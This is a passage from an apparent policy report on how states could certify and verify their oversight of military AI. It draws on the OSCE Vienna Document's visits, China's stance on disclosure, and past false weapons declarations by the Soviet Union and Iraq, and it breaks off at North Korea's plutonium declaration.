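This check is much better at finding mistakes than lies, because allies can agree on what to report. It also covers only exported systems. If the ministry has 100 autonomous systems and exports 12, the buyers' returns don't cover the other 88, which probably include the most sensitive. Even for those 12, the ministry's own forces may use a version with different software.

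Partners in a joint programme would also file separate returns on the same system. Britain and Japan, which are developing a combat aircraft with Italy, disagree about what "autonomous" means and could honestly classify the same missile differently. A mismatch between partners' returns would therefore mean little unless they had agreed on a definition before filing.

Analysts need evidence beyond the annual returns to check systems that a state builds alone and keeps at home. One source is the kind of visit that European states added to their own exchanges of military information.

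## Adding visits to declarations: the OSCE Vienna Document

In the Vienna Document, European states agreed to exchange annual figures on their forces, much as UN members do, and to let each other's officers visit to check them. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) first adopted the document in 1990 and last revised it in 2011. The OSCE's 57 members include the United States, Canada, Russia and the countries of Central Asia. The document is a political commitment, not a legally binding treaty.

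The Vienna Document mainly covers land forces, with some rules for combat aircraft and none for navies. The visits take place in Europe and Central Asia, which leaves out North America and Russia east of the Urals. A scheme for military AI that used the same geographic limits would exempt every test range in the United States.

### The rules over a year

The table gives the main duties under the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*.

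| When | What a state must do |
|---|---|
| By 15 November | Send the others a calendar of next year's large exercises |
| By 15 December | Send figures on the personnel and major weapons of each unit, with its normal location |
| After approving its military budget | Send its defence plans, including policy, training, purchases and spending |
| At least 42 days before an exercise | Notify the others if it involves at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
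| During an exercise of at least 13,000 troops | Invite observers from all the other states |
| On request, up to three times a year | Admit inspectors to an area where another state suspects a large exercise |
| On request, up to a quota | Admit an evaluation visit to a unit it has declared |
| Within 48 hours of a question about unusual military activity | Explain the activity |

An inspection team of up to four people spends up to 48 hours looking over an area, on the ground or from the air, to see whether an exercise is larger than its organisers admit. On an evaluation visit, the visitors spend a day at one unit and compare it with what its state declared.

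The last row covers emergencies. A state that is not satisfied with the explanation it requested can call a meeting with the other state, and then a meeting of all OSCE members.

### One evaluation visit

Suppose the ministry from the earlier examples declares 130 units, including a tank brigade with 90 tanks, and a rival wants to check the brigade. A state must accept one evaluation visit a year for every 60 units or part of 60, up to 15 visits. The other states therefore share a quota of three visits a year to the ministry's units.

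1. The rival names the brigade in a request, at least five days before its team would arrive.
2. The ministry answers within 48 hours. It can refuse if it has used up its quota, if the rival has already had a visit that year, or if something beyond its control, such as a flood, prevents the visit. It can also say that the brigade is unavailable, but it must give a reason, and it can do this only five times a year, for 30 days in total. If the brigade is away, the rival can still visit the empty barracks.
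3. Up to three visitors arrive and have up to 12 hours. The commander briefs them on the brigade's personnel and major weapons.
4. The visitors see the soldiers and tanks in their normal places, with escorts beside them throughout. The ministry can keep them away from sensitive places and equipment, so they may count 90 tanks without looking inside one.
5. The rival writes a report and sends it to every other member.

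No OSCE official then rules on whether the ministry told the truth. If the visitors counted 70 tanks and the commander said the other 20 were under repair, each government decides for itself whether to believe that. Members can also raise the matter at an annual meeting on how well states are carrying out the document.

If the ministry had lied about 13 of its 130 units, three visits to units chosen at random would have only a 27% chance of reaching at least one of the 13. In the ministry's earlier example, the rival needed a detection chance of about 45%, which would take six visits here. The real chance of detection may be higher, because a rival with satellites will ask to see the units it already doubts.

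### Two decades of visits, and ways around them

Visits were routine from 1992 to 2012, when states carried out an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year, according to *Vienna Document*, an encyclopedia article. That makes about 2,800 visits in all. Figures on how many of them revealed a false declaration are hard to find.

A state's allies can use up its inspection quota. Russia and Belarus have often filled theirs early in the year, partly by visiting each other, according to the European Leadership Network's *Assessing the OSCE Toolbox* (2025). No state has to accept more than three inspections a year, so each visit from an ally leaves one fewer for other states. A certificate scheme could avoid this by not counting visits between allies toward the quota.

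The thresholds are another weakness. Western states accused Russia of splitting large exercises into smaller ones that it did not have to report (Tanner, 2025, *European Security in Flux*). The rule applies to troops in the same exercise under a single command, so three exercises of 8,000 troops each, under separate commanders, would put 24,000 soldiers in the field without any notice. For the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus announced about 12,700 troops, 300 below the level that would have required them to invite observers. Western governments thought the true number was several times higher.

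Western states also accused Russia of using snap exercises to avoid giving notice. The document allows a state to wait until an exercise begins to announce it if the troops themselves had no warning. This exception is reasonable, because an army can't test its readiness with six weeks' warning. But neighbours most want notice of surprise drills, because these look much like the start of an attack.

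Drafters of AI rules should expect similar behaviour around any number in a certificate, as in the earlier example of models trained just below a size limit.

### Ukraine, 2014 to 2022

In spring 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to invite foreign officers to see what was happening in the east of the country. The OSCE said the unarmed visitors were there to dispel concerns about military activity. Russian-backed separatists took a German-led team of eight hostage, and the OSCE used quiet diplomacy on their behalf. Ukraine's consent was not enough to protect them, because Ukraine no longer controlled the area.

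According to the encyclopedia article, by October 2014, 27 states had carried out 19 verification visits in Ukraine, while 11 states had carried out five in Russia. Most visits were therefore to the country that wanted witnesses, but the visitors could not enter the areas outside the Ukrainian government's control, where they would have learned the most.

Russia's cooperation became patchy in 2021. Security and Human Rights Monitor's *2011 Vienna Document* reported that in February Russia's senior delegates stayed away from an OSCE seminar on military doctrine for the first time. In April, with Russian forces gathering near Ukraine, Kyiv asked for an explanation and then a meeting, which Russia did not attend. But that same month Russia let in Swedish and Estonian teams who suspected it was not withdrawing troops near Voronezh. According to the European Leadership Network, the teams found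 no evidence of supplies, equipment or vehicles arriving.

The teams may well have been right about what they saw, but a visit in April could not have shown that Russia would invade ten months later.

States tried to use the mechanism again during the second build-up, in December 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. Early in 2022 Russia stopped taking part in the annual exchange of information. On 11 February Ukraine asked Russia to explain the troops on the border, and Russia did not give a satisfactory answer within the 48 hours. Tanner writes that in the last days before the invasion, Russia rejected requests for inspections and refused to attend meetings that the Vienna Document made compulsory.

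### Refusal as a warning

The Vienna Document appears to have failed. Its members had visited each other's military bases for three decades, yet Russia still invaded Ukraine with well over 100,000 troops. The document provided no way to make Russia answer and no penalty for refusing. The European Leadership Network concludes that the process is weak if a powerful state "simply denies the situation."

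The document's defenders can reply that it was meant to prevent wars that start through misunderstanding, not to stop a deliberate invasion like Russia's in February 2022. On this view the document was even useful. A state with an innocent explanation would normally have given it, so Russia's refusal to explain gave warning before the invasion began.

The refusal was a stronger warning if states rarely refuse visits when they are not planning an attack. Suppose an analyst initially put the chance of an invasion at 30%, and thought that a state planning one would refuse visitors 95% of the time. If a state that only wanted to frighten its neighbour would refuse 10% of the time, the refusal should raise the analyst's estimate to 80%. If such a state would refuse half the time, the estimate should rise only to 45%.

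Russia's behaviour in 2021 made the second case more plausible. It had skipped the April meeting and did not invade that spring, so analysts had some reason to think it was bluffing again. By February 2022 there was also much better evidence than Russia's absence from a meeting, since commercial satellites had photographed the troops and the US government was publicly predicting an attack.

The defenders are therefore right about what the refusal meant, but the large powers probably learned little from it. It may have been more useful to smaller states without satellites and to governments that had to persuade a sceptical public, though it gave neither group a way to stop the invasion.

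The refusal was still far more informative than a missing return to the UN arms register, which can result from an administrative delay. Russia had agreed to the visits, had accepted some the year before, and had a fixed time to answer and a short list of acceptable reasons for refusing. A certificate scheme could easily copy these arrangements. They would matter more for AI, because a rival that can't photograph the software may have no other warning. They might also work less well, since an honest ministry has stronger reasons to keep foreigners away from its software than from its tanks.

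### The document in 2026

Most members still exchange information. The European Leadership Network reports that 52 of the 57 sent their figures on time in 2023, and describes the Vienna Document as the main surviving part of Europe's post-Cold War arms control. Russia left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights, in 2021 and the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe in November 2023. There is no public sign that Russia has returned to the Vienna Document's annual exchange, and recent counts of visits are hard to find.

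The text is also out of date. Members are supposed to reissue it at least every five years, according to the OSCE's *Key documents*, which still listed the 2011 version in January 2026. *Vienna Document 2011*, an OSCE news story, acknowledged that this version followed an 11-year deadlock. Any revision needs the consent of every member, including Russia.

The OSCE itself is in somewhat better condition. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2026) describes the organisation as facing "an existential crisis" when Malta took over as chair in 2024. In March 2026, members agreed a budget for the first time in five years, according to Security and Human Rights Monitor's *Postscript* (2026), and the OSCE (2026) announced on 27 November that they had agreed the next one. If members can agree on budgets, new talks on visits are at least conceivable, although Tanner thinks a return to real cooperation is very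 unlikely for now and would preserve the existing tools until political conditions improve.

### What visitors could examine for military AI

The Vienna Document does not cover AI. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025) considers how states could adapt it through voluntary measures. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, expects states to refuse any inspection of software because they do not want adversaries to learn its limitations. It is also very uncertain whether anyone can test military AI well enough to be sure how it will behave.

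Miotto would therefore begin with hardware and plans. States could add AI spending and doctrine to the defence plans they already exchange. They could demonstrate new weapons that use AI, such as an armoured vehicle that finds its own route, without handing over the algorithm. If a drone's navigation failed and it strayed across a border, the state operating it could explain this through the document's procedure for hazardous incidents. According to the European Leadership Network, no state has ever invoked that procedure.

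This approach has some precedent. Between 2013 and 2016, OSCE members adopted 16 voluntary measures on cyber security, including exchanging doctrines and reporting vulnerabilities. States seem fairly willing to describe how they organise their work on software, even when they will not show the software itself.

A rival would learn from these measures what the ministry is buying and why, but much less about whether anyone supervises the ministry. Under a separate code of conduct, the OSCE already asks its members about civilian control of their armed forces, but the European Leadership Network found that some states give superficial answers and that nobody follows them up systematically. States could use visits to follow up on those answers.

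No state is known to have hosted a visit to check its oversight of military AI, so the visit described below is only a sketch. It would follow the Vienna Document's rules on notice, quotas and refusal, and the visitors would go to two places on the same day.

The visitors begin at a drone unit that the rival has picked from the ministry's list. They see the drones in their hangar and write down each type and the software version in its maintenance record. They do not switch anything on. If the unit has 60 drones of four types, this might take two hours.

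They then go to the review office and ask for the file on each of the four types they saw in the hangar. If a type has no file, it has skipped the review. Visitors who started at the office would miss this, because they would see only the files the office chose to keep.

The visitors also choose ten of the office's 40 reviews from the past year. Each file should show who signed it and when, which tests the system went through, what the lawyers concluded and whether the office attached conditions. The ministry can redact test scores, images and anything about how the system finds its targets. If eight of the 40 files lacked a legal opinion, a random sample of ten would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them. Where the ministry has sealed its files with hashes, as described in an earlier section, the visitors can also check that nobody has rewritten them.

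Conversations with the staff may be the most revealing part of a visit. Visitors could ask a reviewer to describe the last system the office rejected, what happened to it, and who can overrule the office. They could also count the desks to judge whether the office has enough reviewers for its workload. Five reviewers would have time to read the files on 40 systems, but probably not on 400.

At a test range, the equivalent would be for visitors to choose one test from the ministry's published standard and watch it, such as a check that a drone turns back when its operator tells it to. A single success would be weak evidence of reliability, but it would show that the range has the equipment and that the staff know the procedure. A ministry that had invented its testing programme would struggle to arrange that in five days.

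The main risk to the host is that visitors who interview reviewers learn the names and faces of people who know the weak points of every new weapon, and whom a foreign intelligence service would like to recruit. The ministry could identify its staff by number and keep an escort in the room, but people speak less freely in front of an escort. A government might reasonably prefer showing visitors its tanks to letting them interview its reviewers.

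### After the visitors leave

A report on a tank brigade stays roughly accurate for a while. If the visitors count 90 tanks on Tuesday, the brigade will probably still have about 90 on Friday. Bringing in another 90 would require trains or transporters, which satellites can see, and building that many tanks would take a factory many months.

Software is much easier to change. The visitors might record that all 60 drones run a version the office approved, which requires an operator to confirm each target. That evening a technician could load another version that attacks without confirmation, and the drones would look the same. The ministry could also copy the new version to 500 drones at bases the visitors never saw. If a forbidden version was already installed, five days' notice would give the ministry enough time to remove it before the visit and reinstall it afterward.

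Letting visitors test the model would not solve this. An expert who tested it all day would learn only about that copy on that day, and the ministry would then have good reason to refuse the next visit.

The visitors can learn more from how the ministry handles changes. Suppose the maintenance records show 52 software updates in a year, while the review office has files on only two. Either the other 50 were too minor to need a review or the office was never told about them, and the visitors can ask which. On a second visit a year later, they can compare the software version on the drones with the one they wrote down, and ask to see the decisions made in between. An office with trained staff and years of consistent files is much harder to create quickly than a new version of a program.

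This works only for updates that leave a record. If the ministry keeps an unreviewed version on a separate drive to load when a war begins, the visitors could check the files every year and find nothing wrong.

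## China's position on disclosing its military AI governance

China does not take part in the Vienna Document, but it has accepted similar measures on its own borders. In agreements signed in 1996 and 1997 with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, it promised to exchange figures on forces within 100 kilometres of their shared borders and to let inspectors check them. On military AI, China has so far offered other governments principles and invited them to talk.

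### What China has proposed

According to Xinhua (2021), China made its first proposal on regulating military AI on 13 December 2021, at a review conference of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The proposal, *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2021), calls on states to keep weapons that use AI under human control and to make sure that people can suspend them at any time. It also asks them to train operators, hold humans responsible for what the weapons do, and avoid the premature use of technology that could cause serious harm.

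Much of this overlaps with the US-led Political Declaration, and the main differences are political. China also asks states not to seek "absolute military advantage" and to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology. The second request is presumably a complaint about American export controls.

In July 2022 China submitted a working paper that divides lethal autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones (China 2022). It lists five features of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, no human controls them at any point in their task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they can teach themselves to do things that people did not expect. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. An army with 500 drones that choose their own targets could therefore truthfully certify that it had no unacceptable weapons, as long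 as an operator could recall the drones.

China has kept to a narrow definition since then. According to Bruun and colleagues, it was one of a few states in the 2025 talks, along with Israel, Russia and the United States, that insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of these weapons. Most states wanted to delete the word, partly because it might leave a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage property.

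The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in October 2023, is mainly about civilian AI. Its military clause asks all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' April 2025 reply to the UN's request for views, repeats this. It also proposes a testing system based on levels of risk and asks each country to improve its own laws "based on their national conditions". This resembles certified national oversight in that each state would write its own rules, but China does not suggest that anyone should certify them.

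On disclosure, the 2021 paper and the 2025 reply only encourage states to exchange views so that they understand each other better. Neither calls on a state to publish its rules, name the office that applies them or answer another government's questions.

Most of these sentences are also about what countries in general should do, whereas a certificate has to state what one country's forces do. China has come closest to such a statement in its latest arms control white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). The paper has a chapter on outer space, cyberspace and AI, the first China has devoted to these fields, according to a summary of Jiang in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*.

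In the white paper, China "highlights the necessity to establish a quality control system" and a mechanism for responding to risks, but this wording doesn't show whether the system already exists or is only an idea. China also makes a claim about its own conduct, that it "strengthens AI-related military ethics and security education", but doesn't specify who receives the education or what it covers. A drafter could turn each statement into a line of a certificate by adding the name of a rule and a date.

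### What China has joined

The table lists China's main choices on military AI texts. The entries for the first two REAIM summits and the November 2026 conference are based on news reports, and the rest are based on official lists or UN voting records.

| Date | Text | China's choice |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | Joined |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration | Not on the US list of endorsers |
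| September 2024 | REAIM blueprint, Seoul | Did not join |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on lethal autonomous weapons | Abstained |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on military AI | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems | Did not oppose |
| February 2026 | REAIM declaration, A Coruña | Not on Spain's list of endorsers |
| November 2026 | Mandate for further talks on autonomous weapons | Did not block the consensus |

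The UN entries come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, which lists the states that voted against each of the three texts and, for the first two, those that abstained. China is on neither list for the military AI resolution, so it either voted in favour, which is much more likely, or was one of the 16 members that did not vote.

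The nuclear resolution demanded human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, which is much broader than the sentence Xi and Biden agreed on in 2024. Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution. China did not, but it may have been among the 44 states that abstained, which the UN's account does not name, so it should not be counted as a supporter.

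The last entry is weak evidence of what China wants. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That is every party to the convention, including China. Two months later, most states at the review conference wanted to begin negotiating a binding treaty, but the conference did not agree to do so. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, attributes this to Russian objections, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes it to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. China consented to the weaker mandate that emerged, as every party had to for it to be adopted.

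China's preference for the UN over smaller groups may partly explain the pattern. In the white paper, China objects to "discriminatory and exclusive rules, standards, and codes of conduct" written by blocs of countries. The description seems to fit the Political Declaration, though the white paper does not name it. But this preference can't fully explain the pattern, because China joined the call to action at The Hague, which was not a UN text. The later REAIM texts were more specific. The Seoul blueprint, for example, called for human control over actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear weapons. China may have objected to the detail, to the hosts' closeness to Washington or to something else.

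A body would therefore be more likely to get certificates from China if it were part of the UN. Even then, China's support for a resolution would be weak evidence that it would file certificates, as with the arms register.

### Intentions or capabilities

China sets out its view of transparency most clearly in the white paper's chapter on nuclear weapons. It says openness should build trust, take account of each country's security, and be voluntary. It argues that "transparency in intentions and policies" has the most practical significance in present conditions. Its best example is its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. China does not apply this argument to AI in the white paper, so extending it to AI, as this section does below, is an inference, although a natural one.

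The argument is that a rival can't tell what weapons are for by counting them. The same drone can defend a coast or support an invasion, and a state with 50 missiles and a plan to use them may be more dangerous than one with 500 and a firm policy of waiting. The argument is also that a policy can be more stable than people assume. China has kept its no-first-use pledge since its first nuclear test in 1964, whereas the American framework on AI in national security lasted 19 months.

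Second, equal disclosure can harm one side more than the other, as Chinese officials and scholars have long argued about nuclear forces. Suppose the weaker of two states has 100 missiles and the stronger has 1,000. Each missile can destroy one enemy missile if its location is known, and the stronger state's defences can stop 40. If neither side knows where the other's missiles are, the weaker state can retaliate with all 100, and 60 get through. If both sides publish the locations of half their missiles, the stronger state can destroy 50 in a first strike, and only 10 of the remaining 50 get through. The weaker state could destroy at most 100 of the stronger state's 1,000 missiles, so the stronger state loses very little of its deterrent.

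Something similar could happen with AI. If a state's targeting software is worse than its rival's, its test results would reveal the weakness and perhaps how to exploit it. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, writes that detailed transparency about China's nuclear forces was never likely. If this second part of the argument is right, China's reluctance to disclose does not show that it is hiding a violation.

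The argument about unequal harm is strong, but the argument about intentions is weaker, mainly because a state that planned to strike first would also promise not to. Intentions can also change in an afternoon, and a rival that had prepared only for the stated policy would have no time to catch up, because building 500 missiles takes years.

In its white paper, for example, China says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) contrasts this with US intelligence that China has put intercontinental missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. China could reply that American missile defences, which it criticises at length in the same document, have raised the minimum. That may well be true, but then a force of almost any size fits the policy, and a rival cannot use the statement to predict how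 large the force will become. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found only a limited explanation for the build-up in the white paper.

The argument about unequal harm should weaken as China's military grows, because a stronger military can reveal more with less risk. China is still behind in nuclear weapons, with about 600 warheads in January 2025 by SIPRI's estimate, against more than 5,000 for the United States. The gap is smaller in AI and drones, and China may be ahead in some categories. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so if wars came to depend on very large numbers of cheap drones, American officials might argue that equal disclosure was unfair to the United States.

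China ties its preference for openness about intentions to "the current international security situation", which leaves it room to change its position. But nothing obliges it to disclose more when it is stronger. A state that has always kept its procedures secret may continue to do so out of habit, and a strong state has less need to reassure others.

### Oversight inside the Chinese military

The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands China's armed forces. The Communist Party and the state each formally have such a commission, but in practice the two are one body, and the forces answer to the Party. Party committees make the main decisions in military units, and political officers share authority with commanders. The defence ministry deals mostly with foreign militaries and the public and does not command troops.

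The value of a Chinese certificate would depend partly on who signed it. The foreign ministry submits China's papers on military AI, but it has no authority over the people who build and test the weapons. When China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile on 11 January 2007, the ministry did not confirm the test until 23 January. Some outside analysts inferred that the diplomats had not known about it beforehand, although the diplomats may have been waiting for permission to speak. A certificate would be better evidence if it came from the commission or named the military office that had supplied the facts.

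The public record on the rules themselves is thin:

- **Nuclear weapons.** China writes in the white paper that it has strict laws and technical safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launches, and that units follow the commission's orders exactly. It gives no comparable account of AI-supported targeting.
- **Testing.** Regulations on testing military equipment took effect in February 2022. State media described them as covering performance tests, operational tests and assessment in service. They apply to equipment generally, and there is no well-known public Chinese equivalent of Directive 3000.09.
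- **Ethics.** The white paper mentions education in AI-related military ethics, but not a code that soldiers or engineers must follow.
- **Legal review.** China joined Additional Protocol I in 1983, so Article 36 binds it. The United States is not bound but has published far more about how it does these reviews.

Outside analysts have tried to learn what China does not disclose. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick's report for CSET, draws on dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare and finds that Chinese defence experts worry about poor data, weak networks and whether they can trust AI systems. This suggests that people inside the defence establishment take reliability seriously, but it does not show that their worries have ever stopped a weapon from entering service.

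Party discipline is probably the strongest check. Li Shangfu ran the department that buys the military's equipment from 2017 to 2022 and then became defence minister. The Party expelled him for corruption in June 2024, so an official who might lie to the commission about a drone's test results has a lot to fear. But the case also suggests that the leadership was poorly informed about its own weapons programmes for several years. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that US intelligence had found serious defects resulting from corruption, including missiles filled with water instead of fuel. Outsiders can't check this assessment, but if it is even partly right, a Chinese certificate could be false without anyone in the leadership intending to deceive.

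Like other domestic checks, such discipline gives a rival little protection against a lie the leadership itself has ordered. Foreign analysts also can't follow the process. The Party announced Li's expulsion but did not say which weapons his conduct had affected.

### Talks with the United States

The first official US-China talks devoted to AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and produced no joint text. The two presidents' statement on nuclear weapons followed that November. In September 2026 the governments agreed on the channel for AI-related incidents and the memorandum on military crisis communications described earlier. They could also use such a channel to ask questions about a certificate, such as why the number of waivers had risen.

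Political disputes can close such a channel when it is most needed. China suspended several military contacts in August 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation over American arms sales to the island. Its long absence from the UN arms register also began with a dispute over Taiwan. If a certificate scheme relied on bilateral talks to clear up doubtful entries, a dispute unrelated to AI could leave those entries unresolved for years.

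Unofficial talks have lasted longer. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together former officials, retired officers and researchers to discuss AI and national security. They have also worked on a shared glossary, which would be useful because the meanings of "autonomous" and "human control" are disputed. The participants can't commit their governments to anything, and a Chinese expert who speaks freely about testing may know little about what happens at a particular test range. The talks are therefore a good way to try out the questions in a certificate, but a poor source of answers to them.

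### What a certificate would newly require

China accepts substantial disclosure, and even inspection, when a treaty applies the same rules to everyone. China's State Council Information Office reports that the country had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. China also supports a binding protocol to verify the ban on biological weapons. It therefore does not object to foreign inspectors in principle, although a chemical plant is much less sensitive than a weapons laboratory.

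The table compares what China has disclosed with what a certificate on military AI would ask for.

| Subject | What China has already disclosed | What a certificate would add |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Its views on human control, testing and responsibility | A statement that its own forces follow them |
| Rules | The existence of general rules on testing equipment | The text or a summary of the rules for AI |
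| Responsible office | The commission's overall command | The office that reviews AI weapons, and whether it can refuse them |
| Weapons | Exports and imports, through the UN arms register | The number of autonomous systems it has reviewed |
| Warnings and incidents | Advance notice of some missile launches | Reports of AI failures that affect other countries |
| Access | Chemical inspections and visits near some borders | A visit to a review office or test range |

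The first three rows should be the easiest for China to accept. China argues that states should be open about their intentions and policies, and the rules for approving a weapon are a matter of policy. Publishing them would not reveal to a rival how good the weapons are. China has also submitted six national reports on how it carries out the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a periodic report on its own conduct would have a precedent. The last three rows are progressively harder, and China would probably not accept a visit to a review office for now.

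Even claims that are easy to verify would still need checking. China says in the white paper that it has submitted annual reports on its military spending to the UN since 2007, but recent reports were missing from the UN's records, as described earlier. They may have arrived late, or an official may have copied an old sentence without checking it. China has no obvious reason to lie about something anyone can look up. Still, if this kind of mistake can go uncorrected in a major government document, it could easily do so in a certificate about something outsiders cannot see.

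Beijing would have similar doubts about an American certificate. China complains in the white paper that the United States withdrew from the treaties on missile defence and intermediate-range missiles. The United States also voted for the UN's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons and against the next one, a change that Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the new administration. A Chinese analyst could read far more about American oversight than an American analyst could about China's, including audits that embarrass the Pentagon. But the Chinese analyst could not see the classified annex to the 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, or know whether it contained exceptions to the rules Washington had certified.

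## Checking a certificate: how false declarations were exposed

Washington and Beijing would each have to judge the other's certificate mostly from outside. Governments have faced the same problem with declarations about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and some of those declarations were false. Four false declarations and one true one suggest what it takes to tell the difference.

### Soviet biological weapons

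The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), Britain's draft included on-site verification, which the United States and the Soviet Union removed. The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention.

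The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Several factories were ready to start producing thousands of tonnes of biological agents within a year of an order.

In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to send each other yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union's reports did not reveal its weapons programme. The forms had no question about offensive programmes until 1991, so until then a state could mislead the others without giving a false answer. A certificate on military AI would need to cover explicitly whatever a rival fears most.

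American intelligence already suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Moscow blamed tainted meat. In its 1986 report *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, the US Defense Intelligence Agency discussed the outbreak and wrote that the United States had monitored the Soviet programme for decades. But Washington could not prove its case from outside the Soviet Union.

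In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The United States and Britain protested to Moscow the following March. They then raised the matter as many as 15 times up to July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Leitenberg recounts that Politburo papers that became available in 2006 show Gorbachev knew about it.

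Boris Yeltsin's government admitted the programme in early 1992, almost 17 years after the convention took effect. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, defected that autumn and gave much more detail. Russia promised access to its military laboratories, but talks on the visits ended in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

The long delay before Pasechnik defected suggests that insiders very rarely talk. If 5,000 people knew enough to expose the programme, one such defection in 14 years means that each of them had about a 1 in 70,000 chance of defecting in a given year. That is far below the 1 in 10,000 in the earlier example of insiders who fear prison.

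The Soviet leaders did not know the full truth either. Leitenberg writes that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. Yeltsin promised to abolish the programme, apparently thinking that a decree would be enough, and left the officials who ran it in their posts. A president could therefore sign a false certificate in good faith.

### Iraq's "full, final and complete" disclosures

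Iraq faced far closer outside scrutiny than the Soviet Union had. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to disclose its weapons of mass destruction and longer-range missiles. A Special Commission of inspectors, UNSCOM, would check the disclosures and supervise the destruction of the weapons. Iraq still deceived the inspectors for four years.

Until mid-1995 Iraq maintained that its biological work had been a small defensive project with ten staff, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). The inspectors doubted this because Iraq had imported large amounts of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, and could not show where it had gone. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) put the quantity in question at 17 tonnes. In this method, called material accounting, inspectors add up what came in,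 subtract what the state can show it used, and ask about the rest.

Iraq then changed its story twice in seven weeks:

- On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for offensive use, but denied putting them into weapons.
- On 4 August it repeated that denial in a written "full, final and complete disclosure".
- On 17 August it withdrew the disclosure and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

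Between the last two dates, Hussein Kamel, a general who had run many of the banned programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for hiding everything. On 20 August an Iraqi minister directed the inspectors to a farm that he said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house they found boxes containing more than half a million pages of documents, although Iraq had said it had destroyed all such records in 1991.

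Kamel deserves only part of the credit. The inspectors had already used the growth medium to get the July admission, and Iraq made its August confession before they interviewed him. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) dates that interview to 22 August. Iraq seems to have made the August confession because it expected him to talk.

But the inspectors had also missed much. In June 1995 they reported a good overall picture of Iraq's missile and chemical programmes and said the remaining uncertainties did not look like a pattern of concealment, according to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*. By October they had learned that Iraq had worked on the nerve agent VX from 1985 to 1990 and made it on an industrial scale. Iraq had admitted only to about a year and a half of laboratory work.

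In *Letter dated 27 January 1999*, ambassadors Türk and van Walsum (1999) circulated UNSCOM's review of its own work. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it until 1995, and that its earlier favourable findings had generally relied on taking Iraq's declarations at face value. If inspectors with cameras and helicopters could make this mistake, an office that only receives certificates would be much more likely to make it.

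Iraq falsely claimed in 1992 that it had destroyed 89 missiles, when it had destroyed only 83. Overstating the number by six helped it hide secret tests and its efforts to build its own missiles. In the same way, a ministry that promised to scrap its forbidden drones, then scrapped 83 and reported 89, would still have six that were recorded as destroyed.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea's account began to lose credibility within about two months. On 4 May 1992 it sent the IAEA its first report on its nuclear material. It declared about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for even a crude bomb (Albright 1994, *North Korean Plutonium Production*), and said it had separated the plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

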